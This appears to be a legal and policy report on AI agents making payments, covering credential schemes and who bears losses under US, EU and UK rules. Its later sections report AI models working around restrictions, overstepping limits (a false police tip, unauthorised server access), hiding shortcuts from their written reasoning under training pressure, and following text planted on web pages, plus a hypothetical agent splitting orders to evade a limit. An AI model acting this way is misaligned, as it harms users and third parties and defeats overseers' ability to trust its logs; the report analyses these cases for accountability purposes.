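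The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for legal entities. The digital version, the vLEI, can also show which people hold which roles in an organisation. GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026) proposes extending this system to companies' AI agents with an Agent Mandate Credential. An authorised officer would issue the credential to an agent, and it would state what kinds of action the agent may take, with whom, up to what amount and until when.

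In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a fixed limit. The agent sends its payment instruction with a chain of credentials linking the company to the officer and the officer to the agent. The payment company checks the chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the payment with the limit. A signed log records each of the agent's actions.

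If a company's agent ordered the 20 cartridges, this chain would show which officer authorized the agent and how much it could spend, which an EU electronic seal does not show. But the credential would not list the cartridges, so the seller would need the order and the log to prove what the agent bought.

GLEIF also distinguishes the fixed content of a mandate from its current state. A valid mandate for $1,000 doesn't show whether the agent has already spent $900 or whether the officer has revoked the mandate. Somebody has to check both at the time of payment. AP2's budget limit has the same weakness, because a wallet can enforce it only by keeping a running total.

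Much of GLEIF's design is unfinished. GLEIF has not yet defined the credential's exact fields or decided whether one agent may pass its authority to another. It also cannot yet prove that the agent running at the time of payment is the configuration the officer authorised. The system can prove an advance authorisation but, as the working paper acknowledges, cannot determine how a court will interpret it. The design would also build on GLEIF's own identifiers, so the foundation has an interest in how courts interpret such authorisations.

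### Adoption by late 2026

Companies use schemes that recognise agents more widely than schemes that record detailed consent. GLEIF reports that Visa's protocol and Mastercard Agent Pay have handled real transactions since December 2025. It mentions Verifiable Intent as part of Agent Pay, but Mastercard announced that integration as a future plan. AP2's designers offer developers sample programs that use simulated payment companies.

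PYMNTS reported in April that Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, where a working group is to review and develop both. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, sees them as a basis for common standards. He describes agents that decide whether, when and how to buy, within limits that their users set.

Competing protocols continue to appear. In October 2026 the AI company Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol with Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, although Shopify and Stripe already supported Visa's protocol (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). A month earlier, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were trying to make their systems work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

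The card industry has no common record of consent yet. Sellers, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the industry's technical standards body, is developing "Intent Services" that would let payment companies register and retrieve this information before, during and after a transaction. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

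### What each scheme records

The table compares the contents of the signed records. For AP2 and Verifiable Intent, it assumes that the user is absent from the checkout.

| | AP2 | Web Bot Auth | Trusted Agent Protocol | Verifiable Intent | Authenticated delegation | GLEIF's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its public key | The operator's key | Its key, on Visa's registry | Its public key | Its own token | Its own identifier |
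| Provider | Yes, if it signs for the user | Yes, as operator | Through the registry | Only through the agent's key | Can appear in the agent's token | No, the company using the agent |
| User | By credential, or only through the provider | No | Link to an account with the seller | Yes, through the card issuer | Yes | The company and its officer |
| Limit | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact goods | Yes | No | The product sought, not an approved basket | Yes | No | Not in the mandate |
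| Original instruction | No | No | No | Only as approved limits | As translated rules | No |
| Model version | No | No | No | No | Can appear in the agent's token | Unresolved |

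## Who bears the loss when an agent's payment is disputed?

If the agent has already paid the seller $800, the consumer will probably complain to her bank before anyone goes to court over the contract. The bank has to decide whether she authorised the payment, which is separate from whether the sale binds her. A card issuer may therefore refund a buyer who still owes the price, and the seller can then sue her for it. A company may also be unable to recover money that a thief sent from its account, even though it never had a contract with the thief.

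In the United States, the rules depend on how the agent paid. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wires and most other bank transfers between businesses. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The EU and the UK each apply one set of rules to nearly all electronic payments.

### A wire for $80,000

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to wire $8,000 to an ink supplier, but the bank receives an $80,000 order signed with the agent's key. In variant (a), the agent misread the amount. In variant (b), the agent followed planted instructions to send the money to a stranger's account. In variant (c), a thief with a copy of the key sent the money to himself.

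Every state has adopted article 4A in nearly the same form, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. Section 4A-202 gives the bank two ways to charge the company. It can show that the company authorised the order or that agency law binds the company to it, which would raise all the difficulties about whether software can have authority. Or it can avoid them by showing that:

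- it had agreed with the company on a security procedure for checking that orders were genuine;
- the procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders;
- it accepted the order in good faith, and followed both the procedure and any written instruction from the company restricting which orders it could accept.

Under article 4A, a payment order that passes a security procedure can take effect as the company's own "whether or not authorized", so the company bears the loss. A valid signature has less effect under UETA, where it is only evidence of who acted. Security procedures under article 4A may use codes and encryption, so checking an agent's digital signature can qualify.

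The reference to written instructions gives companies a useful defence. If the company had told its bank in writing to reject any order above $10,000 from the agent's key, the bank could not charge the company for the $80,000. A limit that exists only in the agent's prompt, or in a mandate the bank never received, would not help. The bank's other safeguards may not catch such an order. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a banking conference that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer.

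A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable, considering the customer's size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks do. In *Patco Construction v People's United Bank* (2012), the federal appeals court in Boston found a bank's procedure unreasonable after thieves sent about $589,000 from a builder's account. The bank asked security questions for almost every transfer, which gave password-stealing software more chances to record the answers, and nobody acted when the bank's system flagged the thieves' transfers as risky. In *Choice Escrow v BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), another appeals court made the customer bear the loss from a fraudulent $440,000 wire, largely because the customer had declined a system in which a second employee had to approve each payment. A company that turns off second approvals so that its agent can pay suppliers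 overnight would be in a similar position.

Under Section 4A-203, the bank must still return the money if the company proves that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone it had entrusted with payments or the security procedure, or from anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained the means to defeat the procedure from a source the company controlled. Whether the company was careful is irrelevant.

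In variant (c), the company therefore bears the loss if the thief copied the key from the company's server, even if the server was well guarded. The company recovers if the key leaked from the bank. The result is less clear if the thief took the key from the AI provider. The company would argue that it did not control the provider's servers, and the bank would answer that the company had entrusted the provider with the security procedure.

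The stranger in variant (b) never had the key, but he arguably gained access to the payment system by steering the agent that operated it. The bank could also argue that the employee who set up the agent indirectly caused the order. Since the company has to prove otherwise, it would probably bear the loss. The company would also bear the loss in variant (a), though it could ask the supplier to return the extra $72,000. Section 4A-205 would help the company if it had agreed with the bank on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a call about unusually large amounts, and only the bank had failed to follow it.

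The drafters of the Code may change these rules. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* announced a fast-track joint project with the American Law Institute on who should bear losses from fraudulent cheques and wires. The project concerns fraud in general, so it might cover variants (b) and (c) but not an agent's misreading that involves no fraud.

### Debit cards and the word "person"

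Federal law, rather than Article 4A, governs consumers' electronic transfers. Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, this is a transfer that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

The definition excludes a transfer by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device (a card, code or other means of reaching the account), unless she has told her bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), applies this exception even when the person exceeds the authority the consumer gave. If a consumer lends her debit card to a relative to buy 2 cartridges and the relative buys 20, the consumer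 is liable to the bank for the full amount.

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent is like the relative. Goodwin considers it largely settled that users who hand their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", are responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, treats as open whether a consumer who connects an agent to her account has "provided" an access device, and what happens if the agent exceeds its instructions or an attacker compromises it.

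The consumer's lawyer could point to CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, which limits "person" to natural persons and organisations. Software is neither, so if only a person can fall within the exception, giving a card to software should not trigger it.

But a transfer is also unauthorised only if a "person" other than the consumer initiated it. If the AI agent is her tool, she initiated the $800 transfer herself and the definition doesn't cover it. If the provider initiated it, the provider counts as a person because it is an organisation, but she gave it access to her card. She could reply that she gave access for only $80, but the commentary on exceeding authority rejects that argument when the borrower is human, and nothing suggests it would fare better when the borrower is a company. Goodwin is therefore probably right about the outcome in variant (a), even though the regulation never mentions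 AI agents.

She also has to deal with the benefit requirement, which the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) identifies as a problem for consumers who dispute an agent's purchase. The 20 delivered cartridges look like a benefit, particularly if she keeps the 2 she wanted. The firm also wonders whether a consumer could argue that somebody fraudulently induced her to give the agent her details by implying that it would never buy 260 of anything. That argument would need evidence that the provider deceived her, and an ordinary software error would not be enough.

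Fraud matters more in variant (b). Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person making it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. If the planted text had tricked the agent into revealing her card details and the stranger had used them, she would have a good claim. But in the ink purchase, the stranger never obtained the card details. He only caused her agent to order too much from an honest seller, so her position is close to that in variant (a).

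The thief in variant (c) plainly had no authority, and she gave him nothing. If the cartridges went to his address, she received no benefit either. The bank must prove that she authorised the transfer. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, from the US government's online code of regulations, limits her loss to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. The bank would then bear at least $750 of the $800. If she waits longer and the thief places another $800 order after those two days, her share can rise to $500. If she ignores the theft for more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, she can become liable without limit for later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

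Her carelessness with the key does not raise these limits, because the official commentary bars a bank from charging a consumer more for negligence, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. The company in the wire example had no such protection, although the cryptography and the theft could be identical.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it defines unauthorised use more narrowly than Regulation E's basic definition does. Use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Goodwin thinks this definition arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the point unclear at best. If a court applied agency law by analogy, the $1,000 mandate would give the consumer's agent apparent authority for the $800 purchase, so the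 card issuer would not have to treat variants (a) and (b) as unauthorised. The thief in variant (c) had only a stolen key, so the issuer would have to bear everything above $50 unless it could show that something the consumer did gave him apparent authority.

Cardholders can also dispute a charge as a billing error when they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. The official commentary counts delivery of the wrong quantity as an error. Cardholders have 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to write to the issuer, and they may withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

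The seller will answer that it delivered what it agreed to sell, since the order was for 20. She has a better argument if she refused the parcel, because then she did not accept the goods. The rule also covers acceptance by her "designee", so the seller might say that her agent accepted for her. But a buyer normally accepts goods only after receiving them, so the agent's order does not count as acceptance. Even so, a buyer cannot escape a valid contract just by refusing delivery, and the seller may still be able to claim its losses if the issuer refunds her.

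At its annual conference in November 2026, The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, held a panel on agents that exceed their instructions. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), the panel discussed how shoppers' grounds for dispute differ between credit and debit cards, and how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. A bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The panel also considered the risk that a shopping task gives software access to more of an account than the purchase needs.

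A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider, which is best able to prevent the misreading, would then pay for the 18 unwanted cartridges. Neither regulation requires this; both mainly allocate losses between consumers and financial institutions. Goodwin notes that common law still governs disputes between users and providers.

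### Consent in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015 (PSD2) and the UK's Payment Services Regulations of 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank or other payment provider. She can consent to a single payment or to a series of payments.

The form of consent matters a great deal when an AI agent makes a payment. If the consumer's bank had agreed to accept her signed mandate as consent to later payments, the $800 payment was probably authorised in variants (a) and (b), because it was within the $1,000 limit. If the bank's terms instead required her to approve each payment in its app, and the agent paid without that approval, the payment was unauthorised. A private instruction to her agent would not normally be part of the consent she gave the bank.

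Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes of a June discussion, gives the example of an agent that spends £202 when its user set a maximum of £200. The payment would be unauthorised if the limit was part of the consent agreed with the bank, but a £199 payment for the wrong product would still be authorised. Participants thought liability was relatively clear for retail agents with predefined mandates, but less clear for agents that take open-ended instructions in conversation.

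For most online payments, the bank must also apply strong customer authentication, which requires two independent factors from different categories: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The authentication must be tied to a specific amount and payee. A consumer who approves an $800 basket with her phone and fingerprint meets these requirements. But if an agent shops for her while she sleeps, it can't provide her fingerprint, and she can't tie her approval to a seller and price that the agent hasn't found yet.

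Some payments don't need fresh authentication, including certain low-value payments and later collections by a seller under an arrangement the customer has already authenticated. These exceptions suit a subscription to one ink supplier better than an agent that can choose among shops. If the bank was required to demand strong authentication and didn't, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently.

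Unlike article 4A, the two systems also do not let a bank infer authorisation from authentication alone. When a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and correctly recorded the payment and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, under article 72 of PSD2, the recorded use of a payment instrument is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In variant (c), her bank therefore cannot defeat her claim just by producing a valid signature from her agent's key.

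The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. In some cases it can charge the customer up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK, and it can charge her the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her credentials. The UK rules protect most online shoppers further, because a consumer who did not act fraudulently bears none of the loss when somebody misuses her payment instrument for a distance purchase. Businesses have weaker rights, because a bank and a large company can agree to exclude article 72 and several other protections.

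European law has another remedy that may help in variants (a) and (b), even if the payment was authorised. A payer can ask her bank to refund a payment initiated through the seller, as card payments usually are, if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and the circumstances. She has eight weeks to ask. If her authorisation was the $1,000 mandate, it specified no exact amount, and $800 is a surprising bill for someone who usually spends $80 on ink. The bank might answer that the agent authorised exactly $800 at the checkout on her behalf, or that anyone who signs a $1,000 mandate should expect an $800 payment. No court appears to have decided whether the mandate or the AI agent's approval at the checkout counts as the authorisation.

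The Clifford Chance notes also mention an existing category that might suit agents, the payment initiation service provider, which is a regulated company that starts payments from an account the customer holds elsewhere. If an AI company operated under such a licence, the customer's bank would refund her for an unauthorised payment and could recover the money from the AI company if that company was responsible. The AI company would have to prove that its part of the process had worked.

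### European reform

In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of PSD2. It would apply directly in every member state after a transition period, so national laws based on PSD2 still governed payments in late 2026. The main changes on liability concern fraud. Banks would have to refund customers tricked by a fraudster impersonating the bank, and online platforms that failed to remove fraudulent content after a warning could have to reimburse the banks. These changes would do little for a consumer whose agent bought too much ink from an honest shop.

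In a July 2026 consultation on payment services, the UK government asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions need to change for AI agents, according to the law firm Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026). Ashfords expects the hardest cases to be payments that a broad permission covers but the user did not reasonably expect. Few users would trust agents if they had to bear every such loss, but the service might be too expensive to offer if providers bore them all. The Financial Conduct Authority is expected to issue guidance, according to the Clifford Chance notes.

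### From the bank to the seller

The table shows who would bear the loss first under each set of rules. It assumes that in Europe the bank accepts the mandate as consent, and that consumers report thefts promptly.

| Payment | (a) Agent misread | (b) Planted text | (c) Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company wire, article 4A | Company, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure | Probably the company, on the same condition | Company, unless the key came from a source outside its control |
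| US debit card, Regulation E | Probably the consumer | Probably the consumer | Bank, apart from at most $50 |
| US credit card, Regulation Z | Probably the consumer, unless a billing dispute succeeds | Probably the consumer, unless a billing dispute succeeds | Card issuer, apart from at most $50 |
| Consumer card, EU or UK | Consumer, unless the refund for unexpected amounts applies | Consumer, unless the refund for unexpected amounts applies | Bank, apart from at most €50 or £35 in most cases |

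The card networks' rules often move the loss again. Their zero-liability policies generally remove the remaining $50 of an American consumer's liability, but they cover unauthorised transactions, so they don't clearly protect someone whose own agent overspent. A card issuer that refunds a customer can often take the money back from the seller through a chargeback. The seller usually bears the loss from online fraud unless the card issuer authenticated the cardholder through an approved system. In variant (c), an honest ink seller may therefore lose both the cartridges and the $800.

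Goodwin reports that Visa requires providers of agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. If a provider's agent sent an $800 order after the user set an $80 limit, the provider might have broken these rules. Compliance will probably protect a provider from network fines, but not from a customer's claim for breach of contract. Large sellers can negotiate contracts that make the provider cover disputed purchases, but a small ink shop may lack the bargaining power.

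Goodwin warns sellers about customers who regret an agent's choice and dispute the charge as a delivery problem. Conversely, a consumer with a genuine complaint that her agent disobeyed her may find no category for it on the dispute form.

### Banks' terms and American regulators

American banks have started to address this risk in their terms. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, customers who let an AI agent interact with the bank's systems are responsible for the agent's errors, including when it "exceeds the authority you gave it". In late November, Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported similar warnings from all three banks.

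These terms probably change little in variant (a), where Regulation E already seems to leave the loss with the consumer. They cannot make her liable for the thief's debit in variant (c), because federal law does not let consumers waive their rights under Regulation E. An agreement can reduce her liability below the regulation's limits but cannot raise it above them. JPMorgan's terms also state that they do not reduce the bank's obligations under applicable law.

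Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions, and that Bank of America is limiting them while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise. Banks also have a commercial interest in restricting agents, because JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, which agents could move to accounts that do. US regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarification.

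Public guidance has been slower to arrive. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that federal banking agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance during 2026, while state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents treat customers unfairly.

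## Can a valid signed record mislead about what the user wanted?

A bank or court deciding who pays for the 20 cartridges will probably start with the signed mandate and the signed order. Neither contains the consumer's instruction to buy 2 cartridges for at most $80, so anyone relying on these records has to infer what she asked for. Valid signatures can make a wrong inference look safe. Even so, the case for signed records is stronger than critics of "non-repudiation" sometimes admit.

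### What signed records do well

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an invented example set in a world without such records. A person accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up her home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because her network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The small models that probed those networks no longer exist, the larger ones report that they stayed within her instructions, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

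If every agent had needed a signed delegation before it could act, the investigators could have followed the signatures back to a person or company. Arbel and colleagues call this link "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. A court may decide that no human is liable, but it can't consider the question until it knows which human was in charge.

Signatures also protect the record of the ink purchase. If the seller changed an order for 2 into an order for 20, the agent's signature would no longer match. The consumer cannot lower the limit in her mandate from $1,000 to $80 once the dispute begins, because the seller has the version she signed. A signature doesn't establish when it was made, since computer clocks can be wrong, but a receipt from an independent time-stamping service can prove that the order existed by a certain moment. The signed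 records also lead back to a person the seller can sue.

Signed records also benefit users. If a provider's agents often order ten times too much, hundreds of sellers will hold signed evidence of those orders that the provider cannot delete. A regulator could compare the orders with customers' complaints.

### The limit and the instruction

At $40 each, the $1,000 mandate permits any order from 1 to 25 cartridges. The seller's check succeeds for all 25 quantities, so a successful check is no evidence that the consumer wanted 20 rather than 2. People set spending limits higher than they expect to need because a refused payment is a nuisance and one mandate may have to cover months of purchases. The limit shows how much the consumer would let the agent spend without asking her again, but it is poor evidence of what she wanted on a particular day.

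Wagman gives a more complicated example. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, reserves a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and agrees to a revised offer from the airline's agent that no longer includes checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

A better mandate could have prevented some of the mistakes in this example more easily than others. Fields for travel dates and quantity would have prevented the mistakes with the flights and the 20 cartridges. The hotel mistake is harder to prevent because the user may never have decided how far from the beach is too far, and she might have accepted 40 minutes in return for a much better room. No list of limits can record a trade-off that she hasn't thought about yet. If a field was missing, a court can ask whether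 the provider should have offered it or the user should have filled it in. If the agent made a bad trade-off, the court has to look at the conversation between the user and the agent, which the signed records usually leave out.

Otsuka and colleagues list five problems that no current technology or regulation solves, including how to check whether an agent's acts match its user's intent. Because language models are non-deterministic, a credential can establish which agent is acting but can't guarantee what it will do. The consumer's agent might correctly buy 2 cartridges in March, April and May, then buy 20 in June under the same mandate and key. The earlier orders would at least help her show that 20 was unusual.

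Wagman adds that a signature cannot prove an agent was free of outside incentives. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but a provider that earned fees from merchants would have a reason to steer customers toward them. Suppose the agent buys 2 cartridges at $40 each from a seller that pays the provider, when another approved seller has them for $30 each. The order complies with the mandate and the instruction. The consumer overpays by $20 and may never find out, because the signed records contain only the offer the agent accepted.

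### Text that a stranger wrote

In variant (b), text that a stranger planted on a web page leads the agent to order 20 cartridges. This works because a language model receives the user's instruction and the page's contents as one stream of text, and nothing reliably stops it from treating a sentence on the page as an instruction. Otsuka and colleagues note that such text can also override the system prompt, the standing instructions that define an agent's role, without changing the underlying model. A check that the right model is running would therefore still pass.

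Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested in *WASP* whether text planted on a website could redirect browsing agents. They set up working copies of a discussion forum and a code-hosting site and gave agents ordinary tasks there. The attacker could only post text, as any user of the site could. The agents began to follow the planted text in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but completed the attacker's task in at most 17%, which the researchers called "security by incompetence".

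The models in that study are more than a year old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist such attacks. But newer agents are also much better at finishing tasks, so they are less likely to fail while carrying out an attacker's instructions. Such failures would have offered little protection in variant (b) anyway, because the ink attack only has to change a number in an order the agent was about to place, whereas several of the attacks in *WASP* required a series of steps on an unfamiliar site.

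Text can steer an agent without containing any hidden command. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose products in a mock online store with randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents' choices depended partly on where a product appeared on the page, and a seller could win sales by rewording its description to suit the agents. The signed order looks the same whether the agent chose the best product or was swayed by the wording. Sellers have always written descriptions to attract buyers, and it's hard to say when this becomes interference with somebody's agent.

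The consumer needs a copy of the page as her agent received it to prove that planted text caused her order. Payment protocols record the seller's checkout but not the other pages the agent visited, and the stranger may have deleted the text by the time the parcel arrives. So she may be unable to show that the case is variant (b) rather than variant (a), an ordinary misreading. If the seller had left the text on its own site, she would then lose the argument that the seller helped cause the mistake, which could cost her money.

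### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and providers often store it. Suppose that, in a dispute over the cartridges, the provider produces a signed log in which the agent wrote that the user needed 20 cartridges for a busy office. The signature helps to show that the model wrote this, but the statement may leave out what led to the order, such as a line in a product review the agent had read.

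Google has published evidence of how such omissions can arise. In training, a program scores a model's work, and the model may learn to get good scores through shortcuts, such as special-casing the tests its code has to pass. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model learned to write about shortcuts less often but kept taking them.

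Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose by about as much as the signs of them, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

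The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. It also did not involve shopping, so the 36.4% figure does not estimate how many of shopping agents' reasons are missing from their logs. But the run does show that training can remove incriminating words from a log while the conduct continues. Google did this by accident, but if courts gave great weight to logged reasoning, other providers would have a commercial motive to train for logs that look innocent.

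Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher than all current models on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. A court examining an old order placed by an agent could face the same difficulty, because researchers may only learn how far to trust a model's reasoning after people have relied on it for months. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that safety monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

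Logged reasoning can still be useful evidence when it counts against the company that produced it. If the log contains "a review recommends ordering 20", the consumer has good evidence of outside influence, since the provider had no reason to invent it. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that nothing influenced the agent. Records made by ordinary software, such as the text she typed and the quantity in the order form, don't depend on what the model writes about its own reasoning. In variant (a), the typed "2" beside the ordered "20" shows the mistake even if the agent logged no reason.

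### One key for many systems

Many agents share an API key, and Otsuka and colleagues report that others use the credentials of human staff, so a valid credential may not show which agent acted, or whether an employee did. Giving every agent its own key would help, but anyone who can copy a model and its key can run both in many places at once. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce a limit of one running copy per key without tying the key to particular hardware.

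A product that looks like one agent to the consumer may also contain several models. One might interpret her message, a second compare prices and a third place the order, all using the same key. The error that changed 2 to 20 could have occurred in any of them, or when one passed its results to the next. The provider might also have replaced a model the night before. Her mandate names only the agent's public key, which stays the same, so it would cover a model that did not exist when she signed.

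This matters a great deal in the user's claim against the provider, though not to the seller, who wants $800 from whoever is responsible for the key. To show carelessness, the user may need to prove that the provider knew a certain version of the model misread quantities and kept using it. The provider may want to blame the company that developed the model, and that company will ask for proof that its model made the mistake.

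Arbel and colleagues think the law will also have to identify individual AI agents in their own right, which they call "thick" identity. They argue that people cannot perfectly control agents that pursue their own goals, so penalties should reach the agents directly, and penalizing the wrong one deters nothing. This seems unnecessary for a disputed ink order, because the consumer and the provider can both pay damages and be deterred by the threat of them. But a court may still need to know which model and version acted to hold the right company liable.

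### The false tip to Philadelphia police

An incident on 18 July 2026 shows how far identification would have helped. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, where it filled in and submitted the form for tips.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model not to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or make destructive submissions, but the company admits that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".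 As in the ink purchase, the model did something that no rule expressly prohibited and no human wanted.

The notification email went to spam, and nobody forwarded the tip to detectives. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them in October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

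If the model's browser had signed the request with Anthropic's key and the police website had checked for such signatures, the site could have recognised an AI company's software within milliseconds and rejected the form. If the site had accepted the form, an officer would have known the next morning whom to call. Either outcome would have been much better than the delay of more than two months.

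But the signature could not have made the tip true or shown that a human wanted to send it. It might not have identified the model or the test either, because a company can use one key for all its software. It might even have made things worse, because a spam filter that lets through signed messages from well-known companies could have passed the tip on to a detective, who might then have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. If the detective took the signature as proof of intent, he or she might also have suspected someone at Anthropic of deliberately misleading the police.

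The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company does not give the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred, so readers cannot tell how common they are.

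A persistent shopping agent could get around a $500 limit on single purchases by splitting an $800 order into two $400 orders. Each would carry a valid signature and comply with the mandate, even though the user set the limit to prevent this kind of spending.

Anthropic had a log of the Philadelphia test from the day it ran, and the delay arose because nobody read it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar experience at the company with more serious incidents. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, it identified transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had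 Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further cases as severe. Signing the transcripts would have protected them from tampering, but it would not have led anyone to the January incident sooner.

In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A signed copy of those instructions would have been authentic, but anyone who relied on it would have concluded that no real system was at risk.

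### When a court reads "signed" as "intended"

Treating the mandate as decisive does little harm in a dispute between the consumer and the seller. She signed it so that sellers could rely on it, and the seller's claim depends on what it could reasonably believe, so her private intention is mostly irrelevant. The harm arises when a court or bank uses the same signature to decide a question about her state of mind.

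| Question | Does the signed $1,000 mandate answer it? |
|---|---|
| Could the seller reasonably rely on the agent's authority? | Largely yes |
| Did the consumer mistakenly believe that her agent was ordering 2? | No |
| Did the provider's agent follow her instruction? | No |
| Was an $800 charge more than she could have expected? | Only in part, since her past spending also matters |

If a judge takes the mandate as proof that she wanted 20 cartridges, she loses her defence of mistake against the seller and her claim against the provider, so the provider gains from its own agent's error. She may also look dishonest when she truthfully denies wanting something she appears to have signed for. A consumer with an $800 dispute usually can't hire an expert to explain the difference between a limit and an instruction, as a large company can.

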